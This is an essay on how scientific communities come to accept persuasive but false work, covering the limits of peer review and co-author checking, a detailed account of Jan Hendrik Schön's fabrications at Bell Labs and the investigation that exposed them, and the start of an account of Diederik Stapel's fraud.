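# Historical cases of expert communities accepting persuasive but false work

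## How experts check research, and what it means for them to accept something false

Scientists and scholars sometimes accept work that is false. They have published results from experiments that nobody carried out, believed in mistaken discoveries for years, and printed articles written as jokes. In two famous cases, qualified people read and approved such work by physicists. Jan Hendrik Schön fabricated results at Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory, around 2000, and Alan Sokal published a deliberately absurd article in a cultural studies journal in 1996.

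The usual safeguard against persuasive but false work is peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Checking starts earlier, with the paper's co-authors, and sometimes ends years later in a retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Weaknesses in these checks matter more now that AI systems can write research papers in large numbers.

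### What each check can catch

Co-authors are closest to the work and can read the notebooks and watch the instrument run, but mostly they don't. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *In Trust We Trust* (2022) that no contributor to a scientific paper has the time or skill to verify what all the others did. One paper on the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors.

Authorship rules can allow researchers to rely on their co-authors' work without checking the data behind it. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) require every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of a paper, but only to "have confidence in the integrity" of what the co-authors contributed. A revision by ICMJE (2026) added that all authors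 should be able to review the supporting data, which is weaker than requiring them to review it. The revision comes close to requiring a review only when academics work with outside institutions such as companies, and then for just one of the academic authors.

Some companies and large collaborations also ask colleagues to read a draft before it goes to a journal. These internal reviewers could ask to see the equipment, but they usually look only at the draft. Still, in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) examined a convenience sample of frauds (cases that were easy to find) and found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them.

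A journal editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without asking anyone else. The editor can see whether the paper suits the journal and looks competent, but often works in a different specialty. According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal is not obliged to send a manuscript out for review or to follow the reviewers' advice. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal therefore means that an editor chose to print the paper, possibly despite reviewers' doubts.

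Reviewers, or referees, are busy volunteers. *Do Journals Have Preferences?* reports that editors at *The Journal of Higher Education* invited an average of four reviewers per manuscript because so many declined, and that a review took about 40 days to complete. Reviewers spend very little of that time on the paper. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*, a study of roughly 400 reviews for three journals, found a median of three hours' work, and *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of 308 researchers, found four.

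A specialist can judge in an afternoon whether a study's question matters, whether the method suits it and whether the conclusion follows, but whether the measurements took place is harder to check. Times Higher Education's *Valuing research rectitude* quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, as saying that if a study reports 200 patients, reviewers and editors assume there were 200. Reviewers have not traditionally thought it their job to ask. *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials* reports that they have historically assessed methods, bias and writing, and largely neglected fraud.

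A reviewer who suspects fraud is in an awkward position. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), the historian of science Melinda Baldwin lists the options: make the accusation in the report, raise it privately with the editor, or recommend rejection on other grounds without mentioning the suspicion. Junior scientists in particular may worry about looking malicious.

Reviewers also disagree a good deal. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One reviewer's rating therefore accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in another's (0.34 squared), so a paper that one journal rejects may be accepted by the next.

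Publication widens a paper's audience from a handful of people to anyone who wants to read it. ICMJE notes that some people think true peer review begins only then. The new readers mostly see the same pages as the reviewers, but there are more of them, they have no deadline, and they can compare the paper with others and notice problems such as the same image appearing in two places. Authors post preprints online before any review, so preprints reach this wider audience first.

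Other researchers then cite the paper, usually after checking it less than a reviewer would, so a hundred citations amount to far fewer than a hundred independent checks. Levy observes that no scientist could check more than a tiny fraction of the work they rely on, even if they did nothing else.

Replication, which means testing a published claim again with new data, checks the claim itself rather than the written account of it. It is also slow, and its results are hard to interpret. When a second laboratory fails to get the same result, the first may have invented it, made a mistake or got it by chance, or the second may have done the experiment badly.

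Retraction is the last step in checking research, and it may never happen. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, revised its retraction guidance in 2025. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, journals should correct a paper if a small error leaves its conclusions intact, and retract it if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable or misrepresented. COPE set no deadline, and in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, an Auckland researcher who has identified many problematic papers, complains that a notice can take many months to appear after the decision to retract. Even then, some copies of the paper may not mention the retraction. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* traced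 30 preprints whose journal versions had been retracted, and only 11 of the preprints clearly indicated it.

### Degrees of acceptance

A community accepts a claim, weakly or strongly, when its members treat it as established. Publication is the weakest form of acceptance, since it takes one editor and perhaps two or three reviewers, each spending an afternoon on the work. Praise is a stronger form, in which colleagues award prizes, write admiring commentaries and invite the author to speak, though they may know the work only from its summary. Citation spreads a claim through the literature, but it does not always show acceptance, since authors also cite work to attack it.

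Building on a claim is a much stronger commitment, because researchers spend months of their own time on work that assumes it is true. A false claim is also most likely to be exposed at this stage, because experiments that depend on it tend to fail. The strongest commitment is to act on the claim outside research, as when doctors change a treatment or investors put money into a product.

Sokal revealed his hoax himself, just after his article appeared. Schön's results won him prizes, and other laboratories spent years trying to build on them. Experts accepted false work in both cases, but the hoax is evidence about only a few people at one journal on one occasion. A false finding that a field believes for decades implicates everyone who taught it, cited it or tried to use it.

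The degrees of acceptance need not come in order. Theranos, the American blood-testing company whose technology did not work as it claimed, had investors and customers while publishing very little. Some commentators have suggested that expecting it to publish more peer-reviewed papers would have exposed it sooner. Baldwin is sceptical that peer review would have done so, though she notes that the scrutiny that helped bring the company down began when a pathologist read a published paper and blogged his doubts.

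### Four sources of false work

Some false work is fabricated, meaning that researchers invented the data, or falsified, meaning that they altered or misreported real data. Some results from honest error, such as a contaminated sample, a bug in the code, or a gap in a proof that the author believes is correct. A hoax paper is one that its authors believe is worthless and submit to see whether a journal will accept it. Unlike a fabricator, a hoaxer wants the deception to be discovered and chooses when to reveal it.

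Selective reporting is the hardest to detect, because every number in the paper may be true. The researcher runs several analyses or studies and publishes only those that gave the desired result. Suppose someone tests 20 effects, none of them real, using the customary threshold that chance alone will cross 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reviewer who receives only one positive result cannot know about the other 19 tests. Journals make this worse when they reject null results, which is why ICMJE tells editors not to exclude studies for lacking a statistically significant finding.

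Fraud and error can be very hard to tell apart. In the 1980s Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher, could not replicate results that her supervisor, the biologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, had published, and eventually accused her of misrepresenting data. Congress got involved, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks. Imanishi-Kari was finally cleared of deliberate wrongdoing, and Baldwin thinks both women were arguably acting in good faith.

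Retractions give a rough idea of the mix of misconduct and error, at least among papers that journals have withdrawn. Fang and colleagues examined all 2,047 retracted articles in the biomedical index PubMed as of May 2012. According to *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals*, they attributed 67.4% to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The misconduct figure includes plagiarism and duplicate publication, which need not involve a false claim. Suspected or actual fraud accounted for 43.4% of all the retractions. These figures don't count selective reporting separately, so they don't show that it is rare.

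### Claims taken on trust and claims open to inspection

The errors a checker can catch also depend on the kind of claim. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, the philosopher Will Fleisher distinguishes two roles that assertions play in research. Evidential assertions add to the field's common stock of evidence, while advocacy assertions put a theory forward for debate. He imagines a biologist, Gerry, who argues that if a test of fossil DNA returns a certain result, then humans domesticated dogs twice. Gerry ran the test and got that result, so he concludes that they did. His report of the test is evidential, and colleagues will generally take his word for it. His opening premise and conclusion are advocacy, and colleagues ought to challenge them.

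Fleisher asks what entitles a researcher to assert something. Levy applies the distinction between advocacy role and evidential role claims to the reader, which makes it more useful for studying false work. On his account, authors give arguments for advocacy role claims but assert evidential role claims without argument. Readers can therefore inspect the support for advocacy claims on the page, but must take evidential claims on trust.

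Suppose a physics paper reports that a sample's electrical resistance fell to zero at a certain temperature. Reviewers who were not in the room must take this claim on trust, because they cannot tell a true reading from an invented one. They can inspect the further claim that the drop shows superconductivity, since any competent physicist can ask whether a short circuit would produce the same curve. Philosophy papers also make both kinds of claim. Levy's example of a claim taken on trust is that the Chinese thinker Mencius worked in the Confucian tradition, which most readers will accept on the author's say-so. Readers can inspect an argument that people can deserve blame even if they lack free will, because they have the premises and can judge whether the conclusion follows.

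Fields differ in how much readers can check for themselves. Levy puts mathematics at one extreme, where readers could in principle verify almost every claim, and historians reporting from the archives near the other. Even in mathematics, errors may still go unnoticed, because proofs can run to many pages and only people with a special interest in the problem will attempt every line. The blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on whether they could have checked the claim. A reviewer who accepts an invented measurement may have done nothing wrong, while one who accepts a broken argument had the means to catch the error but lacked the time, skill or inclination.

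Journals can check more of a paper by asking for raw data, the original records behind its tables and figures. *Can I trust this paper?* recounts that the editor T. Miyakawa did so for 41 manuscripts whose results looked suspiciously beautiful. The authors withdrew 21 of them at once, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results, which left one. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa allows for innocent explanations, such as careless mistakes or authors being unwilling to gather and upload their files. Because he had picked out these manuscripts as suspicious, the numbers are no guide to submissions in general.

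*Let referees see the data* (2016), an editorial in the journal *Scientific Data*, reports that the journal's reviewers evaluated datasets efficiently and without unreasonable burden. This suggests that reviewers can handle data when they are given access, but the journal publishes descriptions of datasets, so its reviewers have little else to judge. A determined fabricator can also invent raw data.

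### The trouble with case histories

Much of what people believe about scientific fraud comes from case histories, but these cover only the frauds that were discovered. Suppose ten frauds have been discovered in some field. There may have been 1,000 fraudulent manuscripts, of which reviewers stopped 900 and later readers exposed ten of the remaining 100. Or there may have been only 20, of which reviewers stopped none and later readers exposed ten. A reader of the ten case histories couldn't tell whether peer review had stopped 90% of the fraudulent manuscripts or none of them.

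The successes of peer review are especially hard to count. Baldwin could not think of a documented case of reviewers uncovering fraud before publication, though she thought it had probably happened. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen, several editors and others replied that they had seen it happen. Such cases stay private because editors owe authors confidentiality, and ICMJE advises journals to delete their copies of rejected manuscripts. Retraction counts are also hard to interpret. *Retractions in Rheumatology* documents a rise in retractions in that specialty but leaves open whether false work or its detection had increased.

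The cases that people retell are also the striking ones, with a rising star, a famous journal or an absurd text. Fame may recur in these stories because it misleads reviewers, or because it attracts investigators and writers. Hindsight makes the cases even harder to interpret. Levy, who defends trust as the default in academic life, notes that the supposed red flags in a deception often fit an honest person just as well. A collection of frauds is not enough to show whether a warning sign is useful, because that also depends on how often the sign appears in honest work.

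Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps. In planted-error tests, researchers insert known flaws into a manuscript and count how many the reviewers notice. Replication projects and systematic searches examine whole batches of published papers, including ones nobody had suspected. Researchers can also use mathematical models to change one feature at a time, such as how readily scientists trust each other's reports, and work out what follows, though models alone can't show how often something happens in practice.

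## The Schön fraud and what the investigation found

Schön joined Bell Labs in 1998, shortly before finishing his PhD at the University of Konstanz in Germany. He worked with Bertram Batlogg, a physicist who had long studied superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance), and Christian Kloc, who grew very pure crystals. Over the next four years Schön announced one breakthrough after another, many of them in the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Bell Labs fired him in September 2002 and made the investigators' report public, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how he did it.

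### The claims and their reception

The group wanted to know whether organic materials, the carbon-based family that includes plastics, could be used in place of silicon. Their main tool was the field-effect transistor. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes it as a thin crystal under a layer of insulator, usually aluminium oxide, with an electrode called the gate on top. A voltage on the gate drives charges of one sign away from the crystal's surface, leaving a layer with an excess of the other sign through which current can flow. Raising the voltage increases the charge in this layer until the insulator breaks down and the device fails.

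Schön said that his oxide layers survived voltages that destroyed everyone else's. He reported that these voltages put enough charge at the surface of crystals that normally conduct poorly to turn them into superconductors. He also claimed to have made the first electrically driven organic laser, in *An Organic Solid State Injection Laser* (2000), and, in late 2001, a transistor from a single molecule. If true, these results pointed towards cheap, flexible electronics and far smaller computer chips.

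According to *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022), Schön's first work at Bell Labs involved measuring real currents through organic crystals. The results were underwhelming, and he began altering the plotted curves to suggest much higher currents. Journal editors then became more interested. Eugenie Samuel Reich, a science journalist who wrote *Plastic Fantastic* (2009) about the case, describes the same sequence in a BJKS Podcast interview, *105. Eugenie Reich (Part 1)*. She says that Schön was frustrated at being unable to publish, and that the first manipulated data date from when he overcame this problem.

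Physicists loved the results. *Science* included Schön's organic transistors in its 2001 breakthrough of the year. *Fakethrough*, a history thesis on the affair (Fischer, 2024), records that he won a German physics prize and that there was widespread talk of a Nobel. James Heath, a chemist at UCLA, saw a German audience give the work the local equivalent of a standing ovation, according to Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002). A Max Planck Institute offered Schön a post as director.

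Schön was also publishing implausibly fast. In a review of Reich's *Plastic Fantastic*, the physicist Myriam Sarachik, a former president of the American Physical Society, counts 45 papers in 2001, or about one every eight days (Sarachik 2009). The historian of science David Kaiser, reviewing the book for *American Scientist* (2009), notes seven in November 2001 alone and remarks that a leading researcher might place a dozen papers in *Science* and *Nature* in a whole career. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson later told *Salon* that everyone should have been suspicious of the data almost immediately, and confessed to "extreme gullibility".

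### Two years of failed replications

Other laboratories tried to build on the work and couldn't. Salon estimated that about 100 groups spent tens of millions of dollars trying. *Lessons from Schon* (2009), an Institute of Physics summary of Reich's findings, gives a more conservative estimate of at least a dozen laboratories and millions of dollars of US government money.

The failures didn't expose Schön, because everyone had an innocent explanation for them. Results in this field depend heavily on the individual sample and on the skill and luck of whoever prepared it. The physicist and research-ethics teacher David Goodstein concludes that failing to reproduce a result in any given sample proved nothing (Goodstein (2002), in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön*). Douglas Natelson of Rice University, who tried to reproduce superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, told Garisto that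 his devices didn't act like Schön's, but that he was new to the technique. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose group was also trying, said that Schön had "magic hands".

A few people objected early. *Defining Data Down* (Derbyshire, 2009) mentions Robert Laughlin, a Stanford Nobel laureate who protested about the quality of the data in August 2000, and Ivan Schuller of the University of California, San Diego, who doubted that the materials could withstand the fields Schön said he was applying.

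Readers of the journals saw little of this doubt. In December 2001, Paul Solomon and colleagues at IBM wrote to *Nature* to question the reasoning in one of the papers. According to *For whom the Bell tolls?* (Farrar, 2002), the journal replied that it did not disagree with Solomon's points, and that Schön had toned down his interpretation after a referee raised similar ones. *Nature* declined to print the letter. Karl Ziemelis, its physical sciences editor, explained that a referee thought the letter added little to the discussion.

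Bell Labs had warnings too. Cherry Murray, its director of physical science research, said that managers learned of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). This seems to conflict with what a company spokesman told Farrar in July 2002, that Bell Labs had acted as soon as anyone questioned the validity of the data, two months earlier. Perhaps the company did not count the autumn complaints as questions about validity. Sloppiness was a reasonable first guess, since Schön did keep terrible records, but managers could have tested it by asking for those records.

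### The duplicated curves

Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo accidentally found the evidence that ended Schön's career while preparing a patent application. They were using his paper to compare their own method with his molecular transistors when they noticed duplicated data. In April 2002, researchers inside Bell Labs passed the concern to Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton.

Sohn and Paul McEuen of Cornell laid the graphs over one another. One was from a paper in *Nature* and the other from a paper in *Science*, and they supposedly described two different single-layer films of molecules. The noise in the curves, small random wiggles caused by the instrument and its surroundings, matched one for one at both ends of the voltage range. Two real devices might well produce curves of the same general shape, but not the same noise. McEuen then found a third graph, for crystals of a different material called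 pentacene, with the same high-voltage tail. He and Sohn found more matches, and the suspicions soon covered six papers, with Schön the only author the six had in common.

Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and sent *Science* a replacement. This explanation was believable for one mix-up, but much less so for three sets of them.

The first pair of graphs appeared in 2001 in two of the world's most widely read journals. Derbyshire is dismayed that nobody noticed the match for two years, but the pair had been in print for much less time than that. The matching pentacene curve was older, dating from early 2000. Referees had a better excuse than readers, because a referee who saw only one copy had nothing to compare it with. Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch physicist who reviewed one of Schön's manuscripts, told Salon that the duplicates were in separate papers, which the journals did not necessarily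 send to the same people.

### The investigation

In late May 2002 Bell Labs appointed a committee of five led by Malcolm Beasley, a Stanford physicist. One member worked at Bell Labs and another at a company spun off from Lucent Technologies, the parent of Bell Labs. Beasley defended their inclusion, saying that insiders could help the others understand the institution.

By 20 June the committee had received allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors, and it chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) describes how the committee sent questionnaires to every co-author and interviewed Schön, Batlogg, Kloc and Zhenan Bao, another principal co-author. The committee asked for the raw data and found that Schön had deleted virtually all of it, reportedly because his old computer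 lacked memory. No working devices survived either. Schön had damaged some during measurement, others had been damaged in transit, and he had thrown the rest away. The machine that had made the remarkable oxide layers no longer produced them.

The plotting software had embedded the processed data for the graphs in electronic drafts of many papers, so the committee could compare the figures point by point instead of by eye. The committee followed the US federal policy on research misconduct, which Goodstein explains only requires investigators to find guilt more likely than not.

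The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. It found six others troubling but lacked compelling evidence of misconduct, and the remaining two had no clear relationship to publications. These are counts of allegations, not papers, and some of the 16 overlapped. Later writers often report them as counts of papers, as Kaiser does when he writes of 24 papers and misconduct in at least 16.

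It sorted the allegations into three classes, which are easiest to understand from an example of each.

Schön had substituted data, presenting the same measurements as coming from different materials, devices or conditions. The clearest case was a *Nature* paper on polythiophene, which graphed electrical resistance against temperature at four densities of surface charge. At the highest density the resistance plunged, which Schön took as evidence of superconductivity. The committee extracted the numbers for the two highest densities from an early draft and divided one set by the other. The ratio was 3.96 at every temperature except at one point.

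Real measurements can't produce a constant ratio. If each reading had an independent random error of only 1%, the ratio would vary by about 1.4% from one point to the next (the errors combine as 1% × √2), even if both states responded to temperature in the same way. A constant ratio means that somebody multiplied one curve by a fixed number to make the other. Schön admitted that the data were invalid and could not say where they had come from. Beasley and colleagues called this a clear and unambiguous case.

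**Unrealistic precision.** Schön had circulated a manuscript describing how he made his oxide layers by sputtering, a standard way of depositing thin films. Rival groups studied it closely because they could not reproduce the layers. The manuscript included a chart of the voltages at which his films broke down, and the voltages formed an almost perfect bell curve.

A chart like this gets smoother only as the number of measurements grows. If about 25 films fall within a narrow range of voltages, chance alone will typically shift that count by about five, or 20%, and the bars will look ragged. With 400 films in the same range, the typical shift is 20, or 5%. The committee calculated that a chart as smooth as Schön's would have required about 5,000 measurements, which is almost unheard of in this sort of work. The bell curve was also the wrong shape, since physicists expected breakdown voltages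 to follow a different distribution.

The manuscript also cast doubt on his other claims. The curve centred on 23 million volts per centimetre, but by one estimate the superconductivity results needed fields as high as 80 million. Very few of his films could have survived such fields, so his long run of successful devices is hard to explain.

**Contradiction of known physics.** A paper on carbon-60 showed resistance falling as the material became superconducting. The committee enlarged one of its 20 curves and found the drop far too sharp. Schön's method charges only the surface of the crystal, so the superconducting layer would be almost two-dimensional, and resistance in such a thin layer should fall over a much broader range of temperatures. Schön then admitted that he had drawn the part of the curve above the transition from a mathematical formula instead of data because, as he told the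 committee, "a smoother curve would look much better".

An alert specialist with only the published paper could have questioned the carbon-60 curve, because the objection depends on physics that anyone in the field knew. The polythiophene ratio was much harder to spot without the numbers behind the graph. The sputtering manuscript falls between the two, because a reader could see that the bell curve was suspiciously neat but had to take the number of films on trust. According to Kaiser, this kind of neatness prompted the first serious inquiry into Schön's work, when a fellow specialist noticed a bell curve with none of the usual jitter.

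### What Schön believed

The committee did not decide whether the effects existed, because it could not confirm or refute them without raw data, devices or witnesses. Schön said that he had observed everything he reported, and that he had altered the graphs only to present his observations more convincingly.

Some people think Schön may have believed that the results he faked were true. Goodstein had long taught that scientists who fake data think they already know the right answer and are only skipping the work of showing it, and he thought Schön fitted this pattern. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, wondered why anyone would risk inventing spectacular results unless he was a "true believer" who hoped to get the credit when someone else confirmed them.

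Reich argues that Schön did not believe he had seen the effects. In her view, a scientist who has honestly fooled himself will try to persuade others with the same evidence that persuaded him, and they will find the mistake if they ask to watch the experiment or look at the data. Schön hid his data and misdescribed his experiments, which only makes sense if he knew that the real evidence would not support his claims.

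Her argument about what Schön saw in the laboratory is convincing. Goodstein could still be right about what he expected, since Schön could have known that his crystals had never superconducted and still have thought that somebody's would.

### Why colleagues believed him

Schön made nearly all the devices, took nearly all the measurements and processed the data himself. Beasley and colleagues found that no co-author or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant physical results. Kloc had seen him taking measurements and working long hours, and Batlogg had done some hands-on work with him at the start. They knew he could do experiments, so it was natural to assume he had done these.

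The distance between Schön's two laboratories helped him a great deal in hiding the fraud. He deposited the crucial oxide layers in Konstanz, on a machine he had used as a student, so he could tell colleagues in New Jersey that the samples and equipment were in Germany. When they asked for samples, he said they had broken in his luggage. He also told his old supervisor in Konstanz that he had achieved things at Bell Labs that he had not. People who had never seen the machine came to credit it with near-magical powers, though the physicists in Konstanz knew it was ordinary. Reich thinks researchers could easily do the same today, since so many of them move between laboratories every two or three years.

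Batlogg's reputation eased many of the remaining doubts. Reich says that when other groups failed, they assumed Schön had a better supervisor, better materials and a better institution. Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida told Salon that reviewers react "almost unconsciously" to eminent names on a manuscript. Batlogg also presented the work at conferences, and Reich found a recording in which he described an experiment he had not done as though he had turned up the field himself. He probably meant only to keep the answer short, but his listeners would have thought a famous experimentalist was vouching for the result.

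Lucent had its own reasons for wanting the results to be real. Its share price was collapsing as the dot-com boom ended, and its physical research laboratory lost half its staff between 1997 and 2001. Schön's work brought the company publicity at almost no cost, and Lucent featured him in its annual report to investors. Because of reorganisation, he also had three different managers within a few months in 2001, so nobody supervised him for long.

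Schön was also very good at finding out what people hoped to see. Reich calls him a mirror of the fantasies of the theoretical physicists at Bell Labs. He listened to their ideas, produced data to match, showed the data to someone else and used the criticism to improve them. Colleagues who saw that he did not understand an effect in his own graphs took this as a sign of honesty, because they thought he could not fake what he did not understand. They did not know that another colleague had already told him how the graph should look. Groups trying to replicate his work helped him in the same way, because when one group told him which settings had failed, he passed this on to the next as advice.

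As a result, Schön's main claims were astonishing but the details looked familiar. Sohn said the data were what one would expect from theory, not from an experiment. Schön didn't always know enough physics to match the theory, though. Sarachik points out that some of his devices needed voltages that would have destroyed them. But a physicist who wanted organic superconductors to exist could still find in the graphs most of what a real discovery ought to show.

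### How referees' questions improved the fraud

Reich obtained correspondence between editors and reviewers on 17 of Schön's submissions. The journals had hurried some of them. *Science* and *Nature* both wanted more papers in materials science and nanotechnology at the time, and Kaiser, citing Reich's book, reports that Schön's papers in *Science* reached print more than 25% faster than the journal's average. *Science*'s editors accepted at least one paper on a single referee's report, against their written policy. Klapwijk said that he had objected to a manuscript and that the journal published it anyway.

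More surprisingly, careful review helped Schön too. Referees told him which further measurement would convince a sceptic, and he supplied it. In one example Reich gives, a reviewer of a submission to *Nature* asked for data from more organic molecules. The request was sensible, because an effect that shows up in several substances is less likely to be a fluke. Schön added the data during the review, the reviewer was satisfied, and the journal published the paper. The added data turned out to duplicate other data in the same paper.

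When asked for additional results, an honest author has to go back to the laboratory, where the experiment may fail, while a fabricator can invent the results in an evening with no such risk. Asking for more results is therefore a good way to check whether a real finding is robust, but a very poor way to detect a fabricated one.

Reich still thinks the referee did some good. Each extra graph gave Schön another chance to make a mistake, and a more suspicious reader could have found the one he made here. She advises sceptics to press for details and get the answers into print. Private criticism can backfire, because a fabricator will fix the flaw before anyone else sees it. Her advice depends on the fabricator eventually making a mistake, and Schön may have been unusually careless. Reich believes he would have got away with it if he had slowed down and invented new noise for each graph instead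 of copying it.

### Who should have caught it

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said that journals can do little to detect misconduct. Ziemelis said that *Nature* had reviewed Schön's papers as rigorously as any others, and that no referee had reported a problem that would prevent publication or questioned the integrity of the data. Donald Levy, a University of Chicago chemist who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that the referees were not at fault. He said they have to assume good faith because evaluating a paper is nearly impossible once a referee considers the possibility of fraud.

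He is right that referees had to take most of what Schön invented on trust. But they could have challenged the carbon-60 curve on physical grounds without suspecting fraud. His defence also doesn't excuse the editors for cutting short the review of extraordinary claims. Anderson complained that exciting papers got less scepticism than mundane ones, and blamed the competition between *Science* and *Nature*.

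Batlogg was in a much better position than any referee to check Schön's work. He led the research group, put his name on many of the papers and could have flown to the laboratory. He first defended himself in a German magazine, saying that a passenger is not to blame when the driver runs a red light. This was poorly received, and Sohn replied that Schön was a learner and Batlogg the licensed driver. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) reports that several physicists said they would have gone straight to the laboratory if a junior colleague had brought them such results. John Singleton of Oxford said he would have been there that same night. Batlogg then conceded that he had trusted Schön too much and scrutinised him too little, though he also said he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers.

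Goodstein warns, however, that collaborations would break down if members had to monitor one another's work. Kloc, for example, sent crystals to groups around the world and could not have watched each of them take measurements.

Beasley and colleagues cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, but found it extremely difficult to judge their professional responsibility because no widely accepted standards existed. They assessed each person by expertise, seniority and level of participation, rather than holding every author responsible for the whole paper, and concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities. The committee noted that Batlogg took appropriate action once colleagues brought him explicit concerns. It also asked whether he should have insisted on more checks than usual, given how exceptional the claims were, but did not resolve the question.

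The committee was perhaps too gentle here. Goodstein's argument is a good defense of Kloc, who had a separate job and did it, but a weak defense of Batlogg, a group leader who shared Schön's field and toured the world presenting Schön's results. Dozens of groups were failing to make the oxide layers, and curiosity about how his own postdoc managed it would have been reason enough for Batlogg to visit Konstanz, even if he didn't suspect fraud. Reich thinks that by the time Batlogg had doubts he was trapped, with his name on ten or more major papers and no evidence strong enough either to retract them or to stand by them.

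Bell Labs might also have exposed the fraud sooner. John Rowell, a former director there, recalled an internal review far stricter than that of the universities, and thought the old processes had been forgotten or abandoned. Laughlin, who had once worked there, said the Bell Labs of old would have descended on the mystery "like a swarm of bees". Former employees may remember the place too fondly, but the company seems to have agreed with some of this, because it began requiring scientists to archive their computer records and to post manuscripts internally for technical comment before publication. The American Physical Society also adopted guidelines on the responsibilities of co-authors.

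### Whether science corrected itself

Goodstein thought that science had corrected itself, as it is supposed to. The correction was also fairly quick. Derbyshire points out that Schön was dismissed less than four years after his first papers, and that the field was young and its effects hard to measure. Richard Friend, a Cambridge physicist who worked on organic electronics, told Farrar before the verdict that two years was a reasonable time to suspend disbelief about a major breakthrough.

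*Lessons from Schon* quotes Reich as saying that science was corrected "only because individual scientists made corrections". Dozens of laboratories had tried and failed to replicate the work, and many people had doubts, but only a couple of researchers became whistleblowers, after seeing the duplicated graphs. That evidence came to light because two people happened to be writing a patent application and because Sohn and McEuen were willing to accuse a prominent scientist, not through any routine check.

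The two sides partly mean different things by self-correction. If it means that a field stops believing false results, physicists were well on the way to doing so before anyone compared the graphs. Dan Ralph of Cornell said that he and his colleagues already had serious doubts about the science, and the claims would probably have faded as more groups gave up on them. If it means finding out that someone invented the data, Goodstein's own account of the field counts against him, because he accepts that failed replications could never have proved that Schön cheated. Without the duplicate graphs, Schön might well have taken up his directorship in Germany with a reputation for experiments that nobody else had the skill to repeat.

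The correction did not undo the harm to people who had relied on Schön's work. Sarachik stresses that graduate students and postdocs lost time at a crucial point in their careers, and Salon found junior professors whose bids for tenure depended on experiments based on his results. Sarachik also notes that other researchers have since achieved some of what Schön claimed, using different methods and materials. If they had done so before anyone caught him, he could have received the credit for discovering it first.

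## Four later cases of unreliable data

Schön had advantages that few fabricators will have, such as a second laboratory on another continent. Four later cases, from social psychology, medicine, physics and economics, help show which of his advantages were more common. University investigators found that Diederik Stapel and Ranga Dias had fabricated data. The other two cases, involving Surgisphere's hospital records and an economics preprint from MIT, ended without a public finding of fabrication, when people publicly associated with the work said they could no longer vouch for the data.

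### Diederik Stapel

Stapel was a leading Dutch social psychologist who specialised in clever, simple experiments on what influences people's judgement. He and a co-author claimed in a 2011 paper in *Science* that disorderly surroundings encourage stereotyping and discrimination. Tilburg University made him dean of his faculty in 2010, and he taught his department's course on research ethics. In late August 2011, three young researchers told the head of department that they suspected him of falsifying data. Tilburg suspended him in early September and soon dismissed him.

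The universities where Stapel had worked, Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg, each set up a committee, and together they examined everything he had published. Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, reports in a letter written with the other two chairs that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Ten dissertations that Stapel had supervised were also at least partly fraudulent. The committees found no sign that any of the students or his 70 co-authors had knowingly taken part.

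The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), published in English as *Flawed Science*, describes Stapel's usual method. He and a student or colleague would work out a theory, design an experiment to test it and prepare all the materials, including the questionnaires and sweets for participants. At Stapel's request, the partner often also drew up a table of the results they expected. Stapel then put the materials in his car and said he was taking them to a school where he had contacts. Instead he threw them in a skip and made up the answers at his computer, using a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later the partner received a data file that confirmed most of their predictions.

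This deceived people who would have spotted a badly designed study. They knew the experiment was sound because they had helped to design it, and they only had to trust that somebody had run it. Many students were grateful to be spared the tedious work of collecting data. In Groningen, Stapel also altered real data from a student assistant before passing them on to the doctoral student. At least once, he responded to a journal's comments in much the same way that Schön had satisfied his referees. He took a dataset back for further analysis and returned it with about ten new observations, which confirmed every hypothesis.

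Stapel was less generous to students who asked questions. When a master's student found suspicious patterns in some data, he told her that if she wanted a job there, she should show she could finish things and just write up the results. Junior researchers twice took their suspicions to staff, in 2010 and 2011, and two professors separately thought his data too good to be true, but nobody followed any of this up. Tilburg's designated confidant for such complaints was the rector, one of the most powerful people in the university, and a student was unlikely to go to him without proof. The three whistleblowers who succeeded had spent months gathering proof.

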